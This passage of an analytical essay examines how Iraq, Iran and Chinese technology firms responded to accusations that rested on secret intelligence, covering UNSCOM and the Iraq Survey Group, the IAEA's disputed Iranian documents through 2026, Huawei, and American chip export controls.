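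Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998, and they left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes. The newspaper reports of spying appeared from January 1999 onwards, so they did not cause the break, but they affected whether inspections could resume. Vest and Madsen (1999) thought the revelations had put an end to UNSCOM, though they also noted that the first press accounts differed on which agencies and techniques were involved. Iraq did not readmit inspectors until late 2002.

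The affair shows why an international body may struggle to vet secret intelligence on behalf of a distrustful target. Governments that supply the body's staff and equipment can collect information through them as well as provide it. As early as 1991, Ekéus had to stop American team leaders from reporting directly to Washington. A UN panel later recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts lent by governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

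### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the 2003 invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group to search for the weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led the inquiry, had been UNSCOM's American deputy chairman. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA had told him about the hidden antennas but had not told his superiors. Although this history might make an Iraqi doubt his impartiality, his report is hard to dismiss as an American excuse because it contradicted nearly every claim about Iraq that senior American officials had made before the war (Priest and Pincus 2004).

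The key findings, which begin with a section called *Regime Strategic Intent*, differ by type of weapon:

| Weapons | What Iraq did after the 1991 war |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | Ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
| Chemical | Secretly destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
| Biological | Apparently destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991–92, but secretly preserved and expanded its ability to make more until about 1995 |
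| Missiles | Hid some until late 1991, and after 1998 designed missiles with ranges well above the limit, none of which reached production |

The biological programme is the clearest case of Iraq continuing work in secret. Between 1992 and 1994 Iraq greatly expanded Al Hakam, a plant whose cover story was that it made biological pesticides. During this expansion, in November 1993, it agreed to long-term UN monitoring, which it had resisted for two years. The Survey Group judged that Iraq abandoned the programme in late 1995, when its economy was at its lowest point, because discovery would have ruined its chances of ending the embargo. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996.

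Iraq's most serious secret work of the decade therefore took place while the country appeared to be moving towards compliance, and it had ended before the angry break of 1998. This sequence counts against the idea that nationalist defiance leads a state to continue its work in secret, at least in Iraq. The missile work fits that idea better, because it sped up after Iraq stopped cooperating. But by then the inspectors had left and Iraq had more money, and either change could explain the increase without public anger.

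Iraq continued some hidden activity until the invasion. Its intelligence service ran undeclared laboratories that tested poisons, sometimes on people, although the Survey Group found no evidence that the laboratories were making chemical weapons. One official had also kept some seed stocks for biological weapons. These were violations, but they did not amount to the arsenal Washington had described.

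The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. It found no written plan and relied heavily on what his subordinates had understood from his occasional remarks. Many of the witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution and preferred to blame people who had died or fled. Its conclusions about what Iraq possessed are firmer because investigators could check them against documents and sites.

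### Why Iraq still acted as if it were guilty

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) explains why the Iraqi government kept concealing things when it had so little left to hide. Admitting more about its past would give the inspectors new reasons to distrust it, and the sanctions would probably continue, as they would if it denied everything. Officials below Saddam made the problem worse because their interests differed from his and he could not fully control them. Even when he authorised a disclosure, they feared that making it would anger him.

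Pauly accepts much of this but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He thinks Washington never convinced Iraq that compliance would be rewarded. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. If officials are afraid to tell the truth, the state imposing sanctions might offer protection to those who do. To make its own promises credible, it would have to say exactly what would end the sanctions and then end them once those conditions were met.

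Recordings of Saddam's meetings suggest that he believed at least part of his story of a foreign plot. In August 1991 he complained that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In 1995 he said he feared that the inspectors' questions were only excuses. Before the inspectors left in 1998, he assured his colleagues that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw". He might have lied to his colleagues too, but the Survey Group's findings largely support this claim. He told them that Iraq could have sanctions with or without inspectors, and on that view it gained nothing by letting the inspectors stay.

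Pauly found no new evidence for another popular theory, that Saddam pretended to have forbidden weapons to frighten Iran and his enemies at home. The Survey Group did find that he wanted to look militarily strong for this purpose, but Pauly thinks Iraqi leaders mainly feared what the United States and its allies would do if they confessed.

American analysts did not take this fear seriously enough. A 2006 CIA review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained and published, faulted them for not looking at events through an "Iraqi prism". An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has forbidden weapons, and that a guilty state would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time and an innocent one only 20%. If the state obstructs, the analyst should raise the chance of guilt to 82%. But if an innocent state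 that distrusts the inspectors would obstruct them 80% of the time, the chance of guilt rises only to 53%, so obstruction is weak evidence of forbidden weapons.

### Sanctions and dependence on the regime

Many argue that sanctions made ordinary Iraqis more dependent on Saddam, because he controlled the scarce goods that still entered the country. Most of the evidence for this concerns the government's money. From late 1996 the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine. The Survey Group found that the programme rescued the economy from terminal decline, and that Iraq raised more than $11 billion outside approved channels between the early 1990s and 2003. About $7.5 billion of this came from trade agreements with other governments, and much of the rest from kickbacks, surcharges and smuggling.

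Front companies and middlemen took a share of this trade. They resemble the new elites that Galtung expected sanctions to create, but the Survey Group did not establish whether they wanted the isolation to last. It found that the regime gave many weapons engineers and nuclear scientists large pay rises in the late 1990s, and stopped former nuclear weapons scientists from leaving their jobs or the country. This is direct evidence of dependence, but only for one small and unusual group.

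None of this measures how far ordinary families relied on the state, or whether relying on it made them more loyal, since a family could need government food and still hate the government. The economic figures are also shaky. Pauly reports that Iraq's annual output fell from $180 billion in 1990 to less than $500 million in 1991, which would be under $30 per person. Much of that fall probably comes from the exchange rate used to convert Iraqi dinars into dollars. The hardship was real, since Iraq had imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the war, but its political effect on the population is still largely a guess.

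### The public case of February 2003

In November 2002, under threat of invasion, Iraq let inspectors return. Hans Blix, who now led them, later recalled that Iraq made an almost frantic effort to find evidence and provide witnesses. But its formal declaration that December mostly repeated old information, which looked like another deception to people who were sure Iraq had weapons.

On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council satellite pictures and played intercepted conversations. The disclosure was partial, because his audience could examine the selected items but not the sources behind them. His central charge, that Iraq had stocks of forbidden weapons and active programmes to make more, was false. An official American inquiry, the WMD Commission, said the intelligence agencies "were simply wrong" but believed what they reported, and it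 found no sign that they had distorted the evidence.

The Carnegie Endowment (2004) was more critical, arguing that the intelligence agencies had themselves misrepresented the intelligence in the public version of their October 2002 estimate, which the CIA released a week before lawmakers were due to vote on the use of force. Analysts can sincerely believe a charge and still publish a misleading summary of the evidence for it. So when an agency chooses which evidence to publish, seeing some of it may make outsiders more confident without making them better informed.

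The inspectors offered a better test but had little time to apply it. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres, and Iraq began destroying them in early March. By then Iraqi officials had concluded that cooperation was pointless. One of them, Husam Muhammad Amin, had told Blix at a dinner in Baghdad in February that war would come whatever either of them did. The inspectors withdrew later in March, before Iraq had finished destroying the missiles, and the invasion began.

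## Iran and the intelligence documents on its nuclear work, 2005–2026

In 2005 the IAEA learned of a collection of documents, most of them from the United States, that appeared to come from a secret Iranian nuclear weapons project. Iran said they were forgeries. Iran could look at some of the pages but not keep copies, because the governments that had supplied them refused to allow it. Later evidence, some of it physical, makes it hard to doubt that Iran did weapons-related work until 2003. The authenticity of several of the documents is still disputed.

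### What the documents described

The agency called the collection the "alleged studies". The IAEA (2011) described more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides and engineering drawings, along with some videos. Some of the documents concerned "green salt", a uranium compound that can be converted into gas for enrichment or into metal. Others dealt with high explosives and with detonators that fire within a microsecond of one another, which an implosion bomb needs because the explosives must squeeze its core evenly from all sides. The rest described work to redesign the nose of the Shahab-3 missile to carry a new spherical payload.

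Some of this work could have had a civilian or conventional military purpose, so much of the suspicion depended on links between the projects. In May 2008 the IAEA could not yet show Iran a connection between the green salt and missile projects. It later saw documents that linked them. The case Iran had to answer in 2008 was therefore weaker than the one the agency published in 2011.

Most of the work described in the documents dated from 2002 and 2003. According to information from several governments, senior Iranian officials ordered a halt in late 2003, and staff then wrote up their results and cleaned or disposed of the equipment. By the time the IAEA heard of the documents, the programme they described had been over for more than a year. Iran's covert purchasing had begun in the late 1980s, so the secrecy of the evidence cannot have caused the earlier concealment, though it could have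 affected what Iran did afterwards.

### What Iran saw and could not keep

Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008) summarises a speech that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, gave to the agency's board in June 2008. He said the IAEA had shown Iranian experts 86 pages on a screen, and they had taken notes for three days. The agency had given Iran a list of the documents but said it could not hand over copies because the United States had refused permission. Soltanieh believed that Iran had seen everything. If he was right, the agency later acquired much more, since the total it described in 2011 was more than ten times as many pages.

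Iran replied with a 117-page rebuttal. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2008) records that Iran confirmed some of the information, mostly criticised the form and format of the documents, and said it needed copies to prove them forged. The agency said it regretted that it could not provide them. It offered to discuss ways of protecting Iran's conventional military secrets, and asked Iran to say which details were true and which were invented and to let inspectors interview the people named and visit three workshops. By September Iran had not met any of these requests.

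Without copies, Iran could not examine the paper, ink or handwriting of pages it had seen only on a screen, so it could fairly complain that forgery was harder to prove. But it could say whether it had employed a certain engineer or run a certain project without having the document that mentioned them, so the refusal of copies was a poor excuse for not answering the agency's other questions.

The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, accepted the complaint but still wanted answers from Iran. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, he called on the supplying governments to let the agency share the documents with Iran, and told Iran to identify what was accurate. In *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, he asked those governments to allow Iran "as much information as possible". The agency complained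 in its August 2009 report that the suppliers' restrictions were making detailed discussions with Iran more difficult.

The accusers also lost some support among other governments by withholding the copies. WikiLeaks' *cable 09UNVIEVIENNA293* (2009), a leaked American account of a board meeting, reports that Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia backed Iran and concentrated their criticism on the states that would not let the IAEA share the documents. These three spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, which had other reasons to defend a developing country's nuclear rights. Because of the secrecy, they could object to the procedure without saying Iran was innocent.

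Soltanieh had told the board that Iran saw 86 pages and could not keep them, but he simplified the grievance for the press. Space Daily quotes him telling reporters that the accused state "has not been given any documents or evidence". This is defensible if "given" means handed over, but few readers would guess that Iranian experts had spent three days taking notes. Showing Iran some of the material did little to prevent the complaint that it had seen nothing.

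Iran also objected when the IAEA showed the material to member states. In a letter of 4 September 2009, which the agency circulated, Iran said that presenting the "falsified" papers again at a briefing had poisoned the atmosphere. North Korea had made a similar protest in 1993.

### The case for forgery

Soltanieh told the board that none of the pages had a classification mark and that the few letters among them did not follow the Defence Ministry's official format. Gareth Porter, an American journalist and persistent critic of the documents, investigated these claims in an article republished by Common Dreams. An unnamed senior IAEA official confirmed to him that the marks were missing but said, "It's not a killer argument." The official suggested that the governments that supplied the documents might have removed the marks, and indicated that the agency had not asked.

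Porter saw no reason for an intelligence service to remove marks that would help prove its documents genuine, but it may do so because a stamp or copy number can lead investigators to whoever leaked the page. His comparison with the Niger uranium papers is harder to answer. The IAEA exposed those papers as forgeries in 2003 by comparing their form, format, contents and signatures with other correspondence. Iran wanted the agency to take the same kind of evidence seriously when it favoured Iran.

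By 2011 the agency had done more to check the documents than Porter found in 2009. It had met several times with the government that supplied them and questioned it about its forensic tests and underlying sources. But the agency was relying partly on the accuser's description of its own checks, which outsiders could not repeat.

The most specific dispute concerns a letter of May 2003 from an engineering firm to Kimia Maadan, a private Iranian company that other documents linked to the green salt project. The letter had nothing to do with green salt. The IAEA's copy was incriminating because it had handwritten notes mentioning people who appear elsewhere in the collection. Iran then produced an original without notes. Porter's official thought Iran might have whited out the notes, and also suggested that the sender had kept a second original with the notes.

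The IAEA argued that the original letter directly linked the documentation to Iran. The letter does show that the supplier had obtained a genuine Iranian business letter, but not who wrote the notes. American officials had been similarly misled over the *Yinhe*, when a real container on the ship's manifest seemed to confirm the presence of the unseen chemicals.

In an earlier article in Common Dreams (2008), Porter gave the American reason for refusing Iran a copy. According to a source who had been briefed, Iranian security officers could have identified the writer from the handwriting. If the notes were genuine, disclosure might have led to someone's death. But the handwriting was also the best way to find out whether they were genuine. A neutral examiner could have compared it with samples from Iranian officials, but would have needed samples from many people to avoid pointing to one of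 them.

Critics also pointed to technical mistakes. Porter cites a February 2006 *Washington Post* story about computer simulations at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. The simulations suggested that the missile studies were meant to accommodate a nuclear weapon, but that none of the designs would have worked. Such mistakes are weak evidence of forgery, because inexperienced engineers make them too, and a forger with expert help could have avoided them.

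ElBaradei doubted a later document, a two-page paper in Persian about a four-year programme to build a neutron initiator, the device that starts the chain reaction in a bomb. Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014), another article by Porter, cites Robert Kelley, a former senior IAEA inspector, as saying that ElBaradei found it unconvincing because it had no identifiable source, official markings or chain of custody. In 2009, ElBaradei resisted American and European pressure to publish an annex on this and other documents. His successor, Yukiya Amano, published one in November 2011.

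Iran's objections went beyond the missing seals. An Iranian response to Amano's annex, in Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, argued that even Persian texts with seals, signatures and official headings would not prove that the papers belonged to Iranian organisations. No copy could have persuaded someone who took missing seals as proof of forgery but did not accept seals as evidence of authenticity. Disclosure would have been more useful to undecided governments.

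### The IAEA's answers in 2011 and 2015

In its 2011 report, the agency judged the information "overall, credible". By then, more than ten governments had supplied material on purchases, travel and finances, and the agency had interviewed people involved. Their accounts agreed on dates, names and technical details. This is stronger evidence than a single leaked collection, but governments share intelligence, so these sources may not all be independent.

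Iran and the agency made a more serious attempt to settle the matter in 2015, as part of the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) set Iran's explanations against its own findings:

| Subject | Iran's explanation | The IAEA's finding |
|---|---|---|
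| Organisation | There was no coordinated weapons programme | A structure suited to coordinating weapons-related work existed before the end of 2003 |
| Fast detonators | Iran wanted to prevent accidents with conventional explosives | Relevant to a bomb, though civilian and conventional uses are growing |
| Modelling of a nuclear device | It never took place | It took place before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, but was incomplete and fragmented |
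| Building at the Parchin military complex | It had always stored chemicals for making explosives | Samples and satellite pictures did not support this |

The agency also visited two workshops described in the documents, and both matched. This makes it less likely that the documents were entirely invented, but a well-informed forger could also have known about real workshops. The agency found that the green salt process was flawed and inferior to the one in Iran's declared programme. A separate military team might have produced such a design, but Iran's critics have to explain why the team did not borrow a better one.

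The evidence became weaker in one area, Iran's alleged production of neutron sources of the kind used in a bomb. The agency concluded that one of its indicators of this work was less convincing than it had thought, and Iran denied doing any. ElBaradei's doubts about the two-page paper therefore look reasonable, although the agency did not call it a forgery. A collection of a thousand pages can be largely genuine and still contain a false or altered document, a possibility that both Iran's blanket denial and the agency's assessment of "overall, credible" tend to obscure.

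Iran damaged its own case at Parchin. After the IAEA first asked for access in February 2012, satellite pictures showed workers covering the main building, altering its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. When Amano visited the building in September 2015, the explosives chamber the agency was looking for was not there. The agency said the changes to the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. Because Iran claimed the evidence against it was forged, it had a strong interest in preserving a site that could clear it, though it may have wanted to hide conventional work.

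The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2025) notes that the nuclear agreement could not take effect until the IAEA closed its investigation. The agency's board voted unanimously to close it on 15 December 2015, without an Iranian confession. Iran's ambassador said he disagreed with some of the findings, while Abbas Araghchi, a deputy foreign minister, said that all measures on past issues were complete, according to The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*.

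For years Iranian officials had called the documents forgeries, and the Americans had kept the originals. Iran still accepted strict limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. This counts against the claim that governments won't comply once they have described an accusation as a foreign plot. The agreement did not require Iran to admit that the charge was true, which probably made it easier to accept.

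### The archive and the uranium traces

In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large collection of files from a warehouse in Tehran. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented some of them on television that April as proof of a nuclear weapons project, and Iran called them fake. The following week President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement, which he had long opposed.

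Israel shared the files with the IAEA, which began a new investigation into whether Iran had failed to declare nuclear material. The archive broadly supported the earlier account of a weapons programme that ended in 2003. On its own, this would not persuade someone who, like Porter, suspected Israel of forging the earlier papers, because Israel could have forged the archive to match them.

Traces of uranium are harder to dismiss than documents. Inspectors took samples at three undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020 and found processed uranium at all of them. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran had still not given a technically credible explanation for two of the sites, Turquzabad and Varamin, by February 2025. Iran later suggested that sabotage had caused the contamination. A hostile state could conceivably plant uranium particles, but that would be much more difficult than forging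 a letter.

Marivan, the third site, also figured in the earlier dispute. The 2011 report had said, based on information from one government, that Iran carried out a large explosives experiment there in 2003. Iran denied this. The agency later assessed that Iran had conducted explosive experiments at Marivan in preparation for using neutron detectors. Iran attributed the uranium to a mine and laboratory that another country had once operated there, and the agency called this possible. The finding about the experiments stood, so Iran's general denial of 2008 now looks false on at least one important point, whatever the truth about the handwritten notes.

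### The best argument for withholding

The archive also provided the strongest case for withholding evidence from an accused state. Citing documents that Israel had taken from Tehran, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2022 that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA papers in the mid-2000s and circulated them among senior officials, who used them to prepare cover stories. In a May 2025 report, the IAEA said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents.

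If the newspaper's account is right, Iran could learn what the inspectors suspected before they asked, and fit its answers to what they knew. The discussions about detonators show how hard this is to recognise from outside. In 2014 Iran gave the agency a list of five accidents that it said had led it to develop safer detonators. The agency replied that the accidents did not fit the dates of the programme. The following year Iran listed six more, all in the right period, though at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. A government inventing an excuse might behave like this, but so might officials who had looked in the wrong file the first time.

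But the argument for withholding has limits. Iran allegedly drew on the agency's own confidential papers, so restricting the copies it officially received did not solve the problem. If the target has already read part of the file, keeping it secret mostly affects neutral governments and the public. Physical sampling is also less vulnerable to a prepared story. Iran knew for years what inspectors suspected at Parchin, but its explanation for the building did not match the samples.

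The leak complicates the proposal that an international body should vet intelligence in confidence. A supplier of intelligence will hesitate to give its best evidence to an agency whose papers reach the accused state, and will probably send summaries instead. The agency then has less evidence to answer a charge of forgery.

### What Iran did openly and what it hid

While Iran disputed the documents, it refused some demands publicly and hid other work. It openly continued enriching uranium after the UN Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment. In September 2008, the IAEA reported that Iran was running about 3,800 centrifuges at Natanz under the agency's surveillance and installing more. Iranian leaders presented enrichment as a national right, so refusing openly could win them public approval.

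Over the same years Iran was secretly building another enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom. It declared the plant in 2009, and the IAEA later wrote that Iran had done so only after the agency learned about it from other sources. Some computer modelling of a nuclear device continued until 2009. The IAEA found no credible indications of weapons-related work after that year.

At Fordow, Iran did forbidden work in secret while complaining about undisclosed evidence, but it did not appear to comply with the order to stop enriching. Fear of an air strike explains the secrecy better than anger over the documents does, since Iran put the plant inside a mountain. The modelling fits the definition of covert continuation more closely. It was a small remnant of a programme that Iran had largely shut down under the threat of war, before anyone had shown Iran the alleged studies.

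### The finding of June 2025 and the wars that followed

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities at three sites, as part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran replied that the agency was relying on "forged documents" from Israel. On 12 June the agency's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran announced the same day that it would open another enrichment plant at an undisclosed secure location.

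Israel began bombing Iran the next morning, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, so no one can say how Iran would have responded to the board's finding alone. Iran's announcement suggests open defiance with some concealment, because it revealed the new plant but kept its location secret.

After the attacks, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left. Some returned in late August, and in September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile triggered the return of the UN sanctions lifted by the 2015 agreement, and the sanctions came back into force at the end of September. Inspectors visited undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones. In November the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. Negotiations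 and another war followed in 2026.

Iran claimed throughout that evidence against it was forged, but this can explain only a little of its behaviour. Iranian officials also accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext for the attack and of failing to condemn it. A state that has just been bombed has reason to fear that inspectors' reports will help attackers find targets, even if all the documents are authentic. Iraq's concealment after the Osirak raid is hard to interpret for the same reason.

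The Arms Control Association reports that in August 2022 President Ebrahim Raisi refused to return to the nuclear agreement until the IAEA closed its second investigation, which made the inquiry a direct obstacle to compliance. But later Iranian statements suggested that Tehran would settle the questions in exchange for sanctions relief or a deal with Washington. It seems to have used the investigation partly as leverage.

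### What Iranians told pollsters

*Economic Sanctions and Nationalist Solidarity* (Farzanegan and Gholipour, 2026) compares Iranians' answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, from 2005 and 2020. It treats 2005 as before international sanctions and 2020 as a period of severe sanctions.

| Share of respondents who | 2005 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| gave priority to strong defence forces | 12.6% | 35.4% |
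| were very proud of their nationality | 62.8% | 83.5% |
| had a great deal of confidence in the armed forces | 21.4% | 70.2% |

Confidence in the civilian government and parliament rose only slightly. If outside pressure caused these changes, it strengthened national feeling and confidence in the army much more than confidence in elected politicians. In the Russian experiments, by contrast, reminders of sanctions produced no clear rise in support for the leadership, but Frye did not ask separately about the army.

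The survey cannot show that sanctions were the cause. Farzanegan and Gholipour controlled for many differences between individual respondents, but every respondent in the 2005 sample answered before the international sanctions and every respondent in the 2020 sample under them. Their analysis therefore cannot separate the effect of sanctions from the effects of anything else that changed in Iran over those 15 years. Islamic State had seized territory in neighbouring Iraq, and in January 2020 an American drone had killed General Qassem Soleimani, Iran's best-known commander. Either event could have increased confidence in the armed forces. Some respondents may also have become more afraid to criticise them.

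A better study would compare Iranians badly hurt by sanctions with similar people who were hardly affected, as Seitz and Zazzaro did with gas users in Ukraine. Even that would not isolate the effect of secrecy, because Iranians under sanctions faced blocked bank payments, falling oil income and rising prices, and the survey had no question about whether they had heard of the alleged studies.

Polls on the nuclear programme come closer to the policy under dispute. In December 2012 Gallup asked Iranians by telephone whether their country should continue developing nuclear power given the scale of the sanctions. About 63% said yes and 17% said no. Far more blamed the United States for the sanctions than blamed their own government. This shows substantial support for open refusal during real hardship. But the question was about nuclear power, which Iran was developing openly, so the poll can't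 show whether Iranians would have approved of secret work on a bomb. And because Gallup mentioned sanctions to everyone, the poll can't show whether sanctions raised or lowered support for nuclear power.

Opinion since June 2025 is even harder to interpret. Air raids killed civilians as well as commanders and scientists, and people can rally against an attack without holding any view on the IAEA's evidence. The Iranian authorities also arrested hundreds of people on suspicion of spying after the first war, which gave Iranians reason to be careful when answering telephone polls about the nuclear programme.

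## Chinese technology firms and American security accusations, 2018–2026

American officials have called Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and mobile network equipment, a security risk for more than a decade. Much of their case is that Beijing could order the company to spy through the networks it builds, whether or not it has ever done so. Inspectors could check the accusation against the *Yinhe* by opening every container on the ship, but no search can show how a company would respond to future orders.

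### The published and unpublished cases against Huawei

In 2012 a committee of the House of Representatives advised American companies not to buy from Huawei, and kept part of its reasoning in a classified annex. In August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying the company's equipment. That December Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States. The published charges accused her of misleading banks about Huawei's business in Iran, not of spying on phone networks. In May 2019 the Commerce Department, citing the Iran case, put Huawei on its Entity List, which required American companies to get a licence to supply it.

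American diplomats were meanwhile urging allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, warning that China could use the company for espionage. Hardly anyone outside government could test that warning, whereas the Iran charges could be tested in court. A Chinese reader who followed both might reasonably conclude that prosecutors had charged Huawei with what they could prove because Washington wanted to stop it for other reasons, though the espionage warning could still have been correct.

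In February 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had shared intelligence on Huawei with Britain and Germany in late 2019. The officials said Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through access points meant for the police. Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, said publicly that the United States had evidence of this capability. The officials would not say whether they had seen Huawei use it, so their claims, even if true, did not show that the company had spied. Huawei denied having the capability.

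Britain could compare the American claim with its own findings, because a centre overseen by British intelligence had been examining Huawei's equipment since 2010. In March 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious flaws in the company's software, but British cyber-security officials did not think the Chinese state had caused them. In January 2020 Britain, apparently unpersuaded by American intelligence, decided to let Huawei supply a limited share of the less sensitive parts of its 5G network. It reversed this decision in July, after new American limits on Huawei's chip supply made the security of the company's future products harder to judge.

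### Patriotism and phone sales

Huawei and the Chinese government both cited the lack of proof in their defence. Guo Ping, one of the company's chairmen, told an industry conference in early 2019 that the Americans had no evidence. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the case against Huawei deliberate political suppression. President Trump made Wang's claim easier to believe. He told Reuters in December 2018 that he would intervene in Meng's case if it helped him get a trade deal with China, and the following May he called Huawei very dangerous but suggested that a trade deal might include it.

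Nine days after Meng's arrest, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It freed them in September 2021, on the day she was released, but denied any connection. To go home, Meng had accepted a statement of facts that described how she misled a bank. Crowds and state television still welcomed her at Shenzhen as a heroine. The government had arranged much of the coverage, so the welcome is weak evidence of what most people thought, but her published admission evidently did not stop officials from presenting her as the victim of a plot.

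Phone sales are the closest thing to a measure of how the public behaved. According to Canalys, a market research firm, Huawei's phone shipments within China rose 66% in the third quarter of 2019 from a year earlier, and its market share reached 42%. Patriotic buying is one plausible reason. Another is that Huawei may have pushed its phones harder at home because the Entity List had cut its new models off from Google's apps, which mattered to buyers in Europe but not in China, where Google's services are blocked. Sales figures can't separate the two explanations.

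Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who is Meng's father, tried to temper the patriotism. He told Chinese reporters in May 2019 that people should not treat buying a Huawei phone as a test of loyalty, and that members of his own family used iPhones. Patriotic buying could not make up for a shortage of parts, and Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, after the United States restricted its supply of chips and the company sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor.

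The experiments by Steinberg and Tan are better evidence of opinion. Reading about American protectionism made Chinese respondents less supportive of technology cooperation. But they read about closed markets, not security accusations, so the results do not show how much the lack of public evidence for such accusations added to the backlash.

Chinese commentators now explain later measures through the Huawei case. The introduction to Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, dates the campaign against Chinese high technology to the first Trump administration and presents Huawei's listing as the emblematic case. *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* (Cai and Wang, 2025), a paper on the "war-like" character of American technology policy, compares export controls and investment screening to the military strategies of attrition,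 denial and punishment, and concludes that the two opposing American parties pursued the same core aim. A reader who accepts this account will see each new accusation as another step in the campaign and give less weight to the evidence for it.

### Chip controls and self-reliance

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, saying that China was using such chips to modernise its armed forces. China had broken no agreement by seeking the chips, and its military ambitions were well known, so the argument was mainly about American motives. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has described such restrictions as a way for "some countries" to limit others' access to technology under the banner of national security, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet relaying The Washington Post.

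China was trying to make more of its own chips before the controls. The state had set up a large semiconductor fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for more domestic production. The controls gave Chinese AI companies more reason to buy Chinese chips, which were slower than the American ones they had been able to import. In May 2024 the government created a third chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). No one can say how much of that it would have spent without the controls.

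Some of the substitutes work. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, Huawei built its own phone operating system, HarmonyOS, after losing access to Google's Android. In August 2023, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese AI industry that is also working around a shortage of computing power through its hardware, open models and data.

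Supply was still tight in 2025. That June, Jeffrey Kessler, an American export control official, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade. If the median is roughly right, the chips smuggled in 2024 equalled about 70% of Kessler's maximum for Huawei's 2025 output, though the smuggled chips were probably better. American prosecutors confirmed that the trade exists when they announced a case in December 2025 involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

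Neither the domestic chips nor the smuggled ones are evidence of covert continuation, since China never promised to stop building AI. The smugglers break American law, and profit is enough to explain why. The figures still matter for a halt, because if tens of thousands of chips can cross a border without the seller's government knowing where they are, a state that wanted to hide a training run might have the hardware for it. This is an inference from the chip trade and is not evidence of whether a government would choose to cheat.

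By 2025 China's push for self-reliance no longer depended on American restrictions. That July the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 there, a chip weakened to satisfy American export rules. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the decision angered national security experts in Washington. The Chinese authorities did not welcome it either. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. The regulator had accused a foreign company of creating a security risk without publishing its proof, much as the United States had done with Huawei.

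Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States was selling China its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that senior Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The insult may have influenced the regulators, much as Israelis hardened their views in response to labels that cost them very little. But Beijing also wanted customers for its own chip makers, so it might have discouraged the purchases anyway.

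### The charge of copying American models

In 2026, the United States accused Chinese companies of distilling other people's AI models without permission, and it gave more detail as the year went on. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models to produce a smaller, cheaper version.

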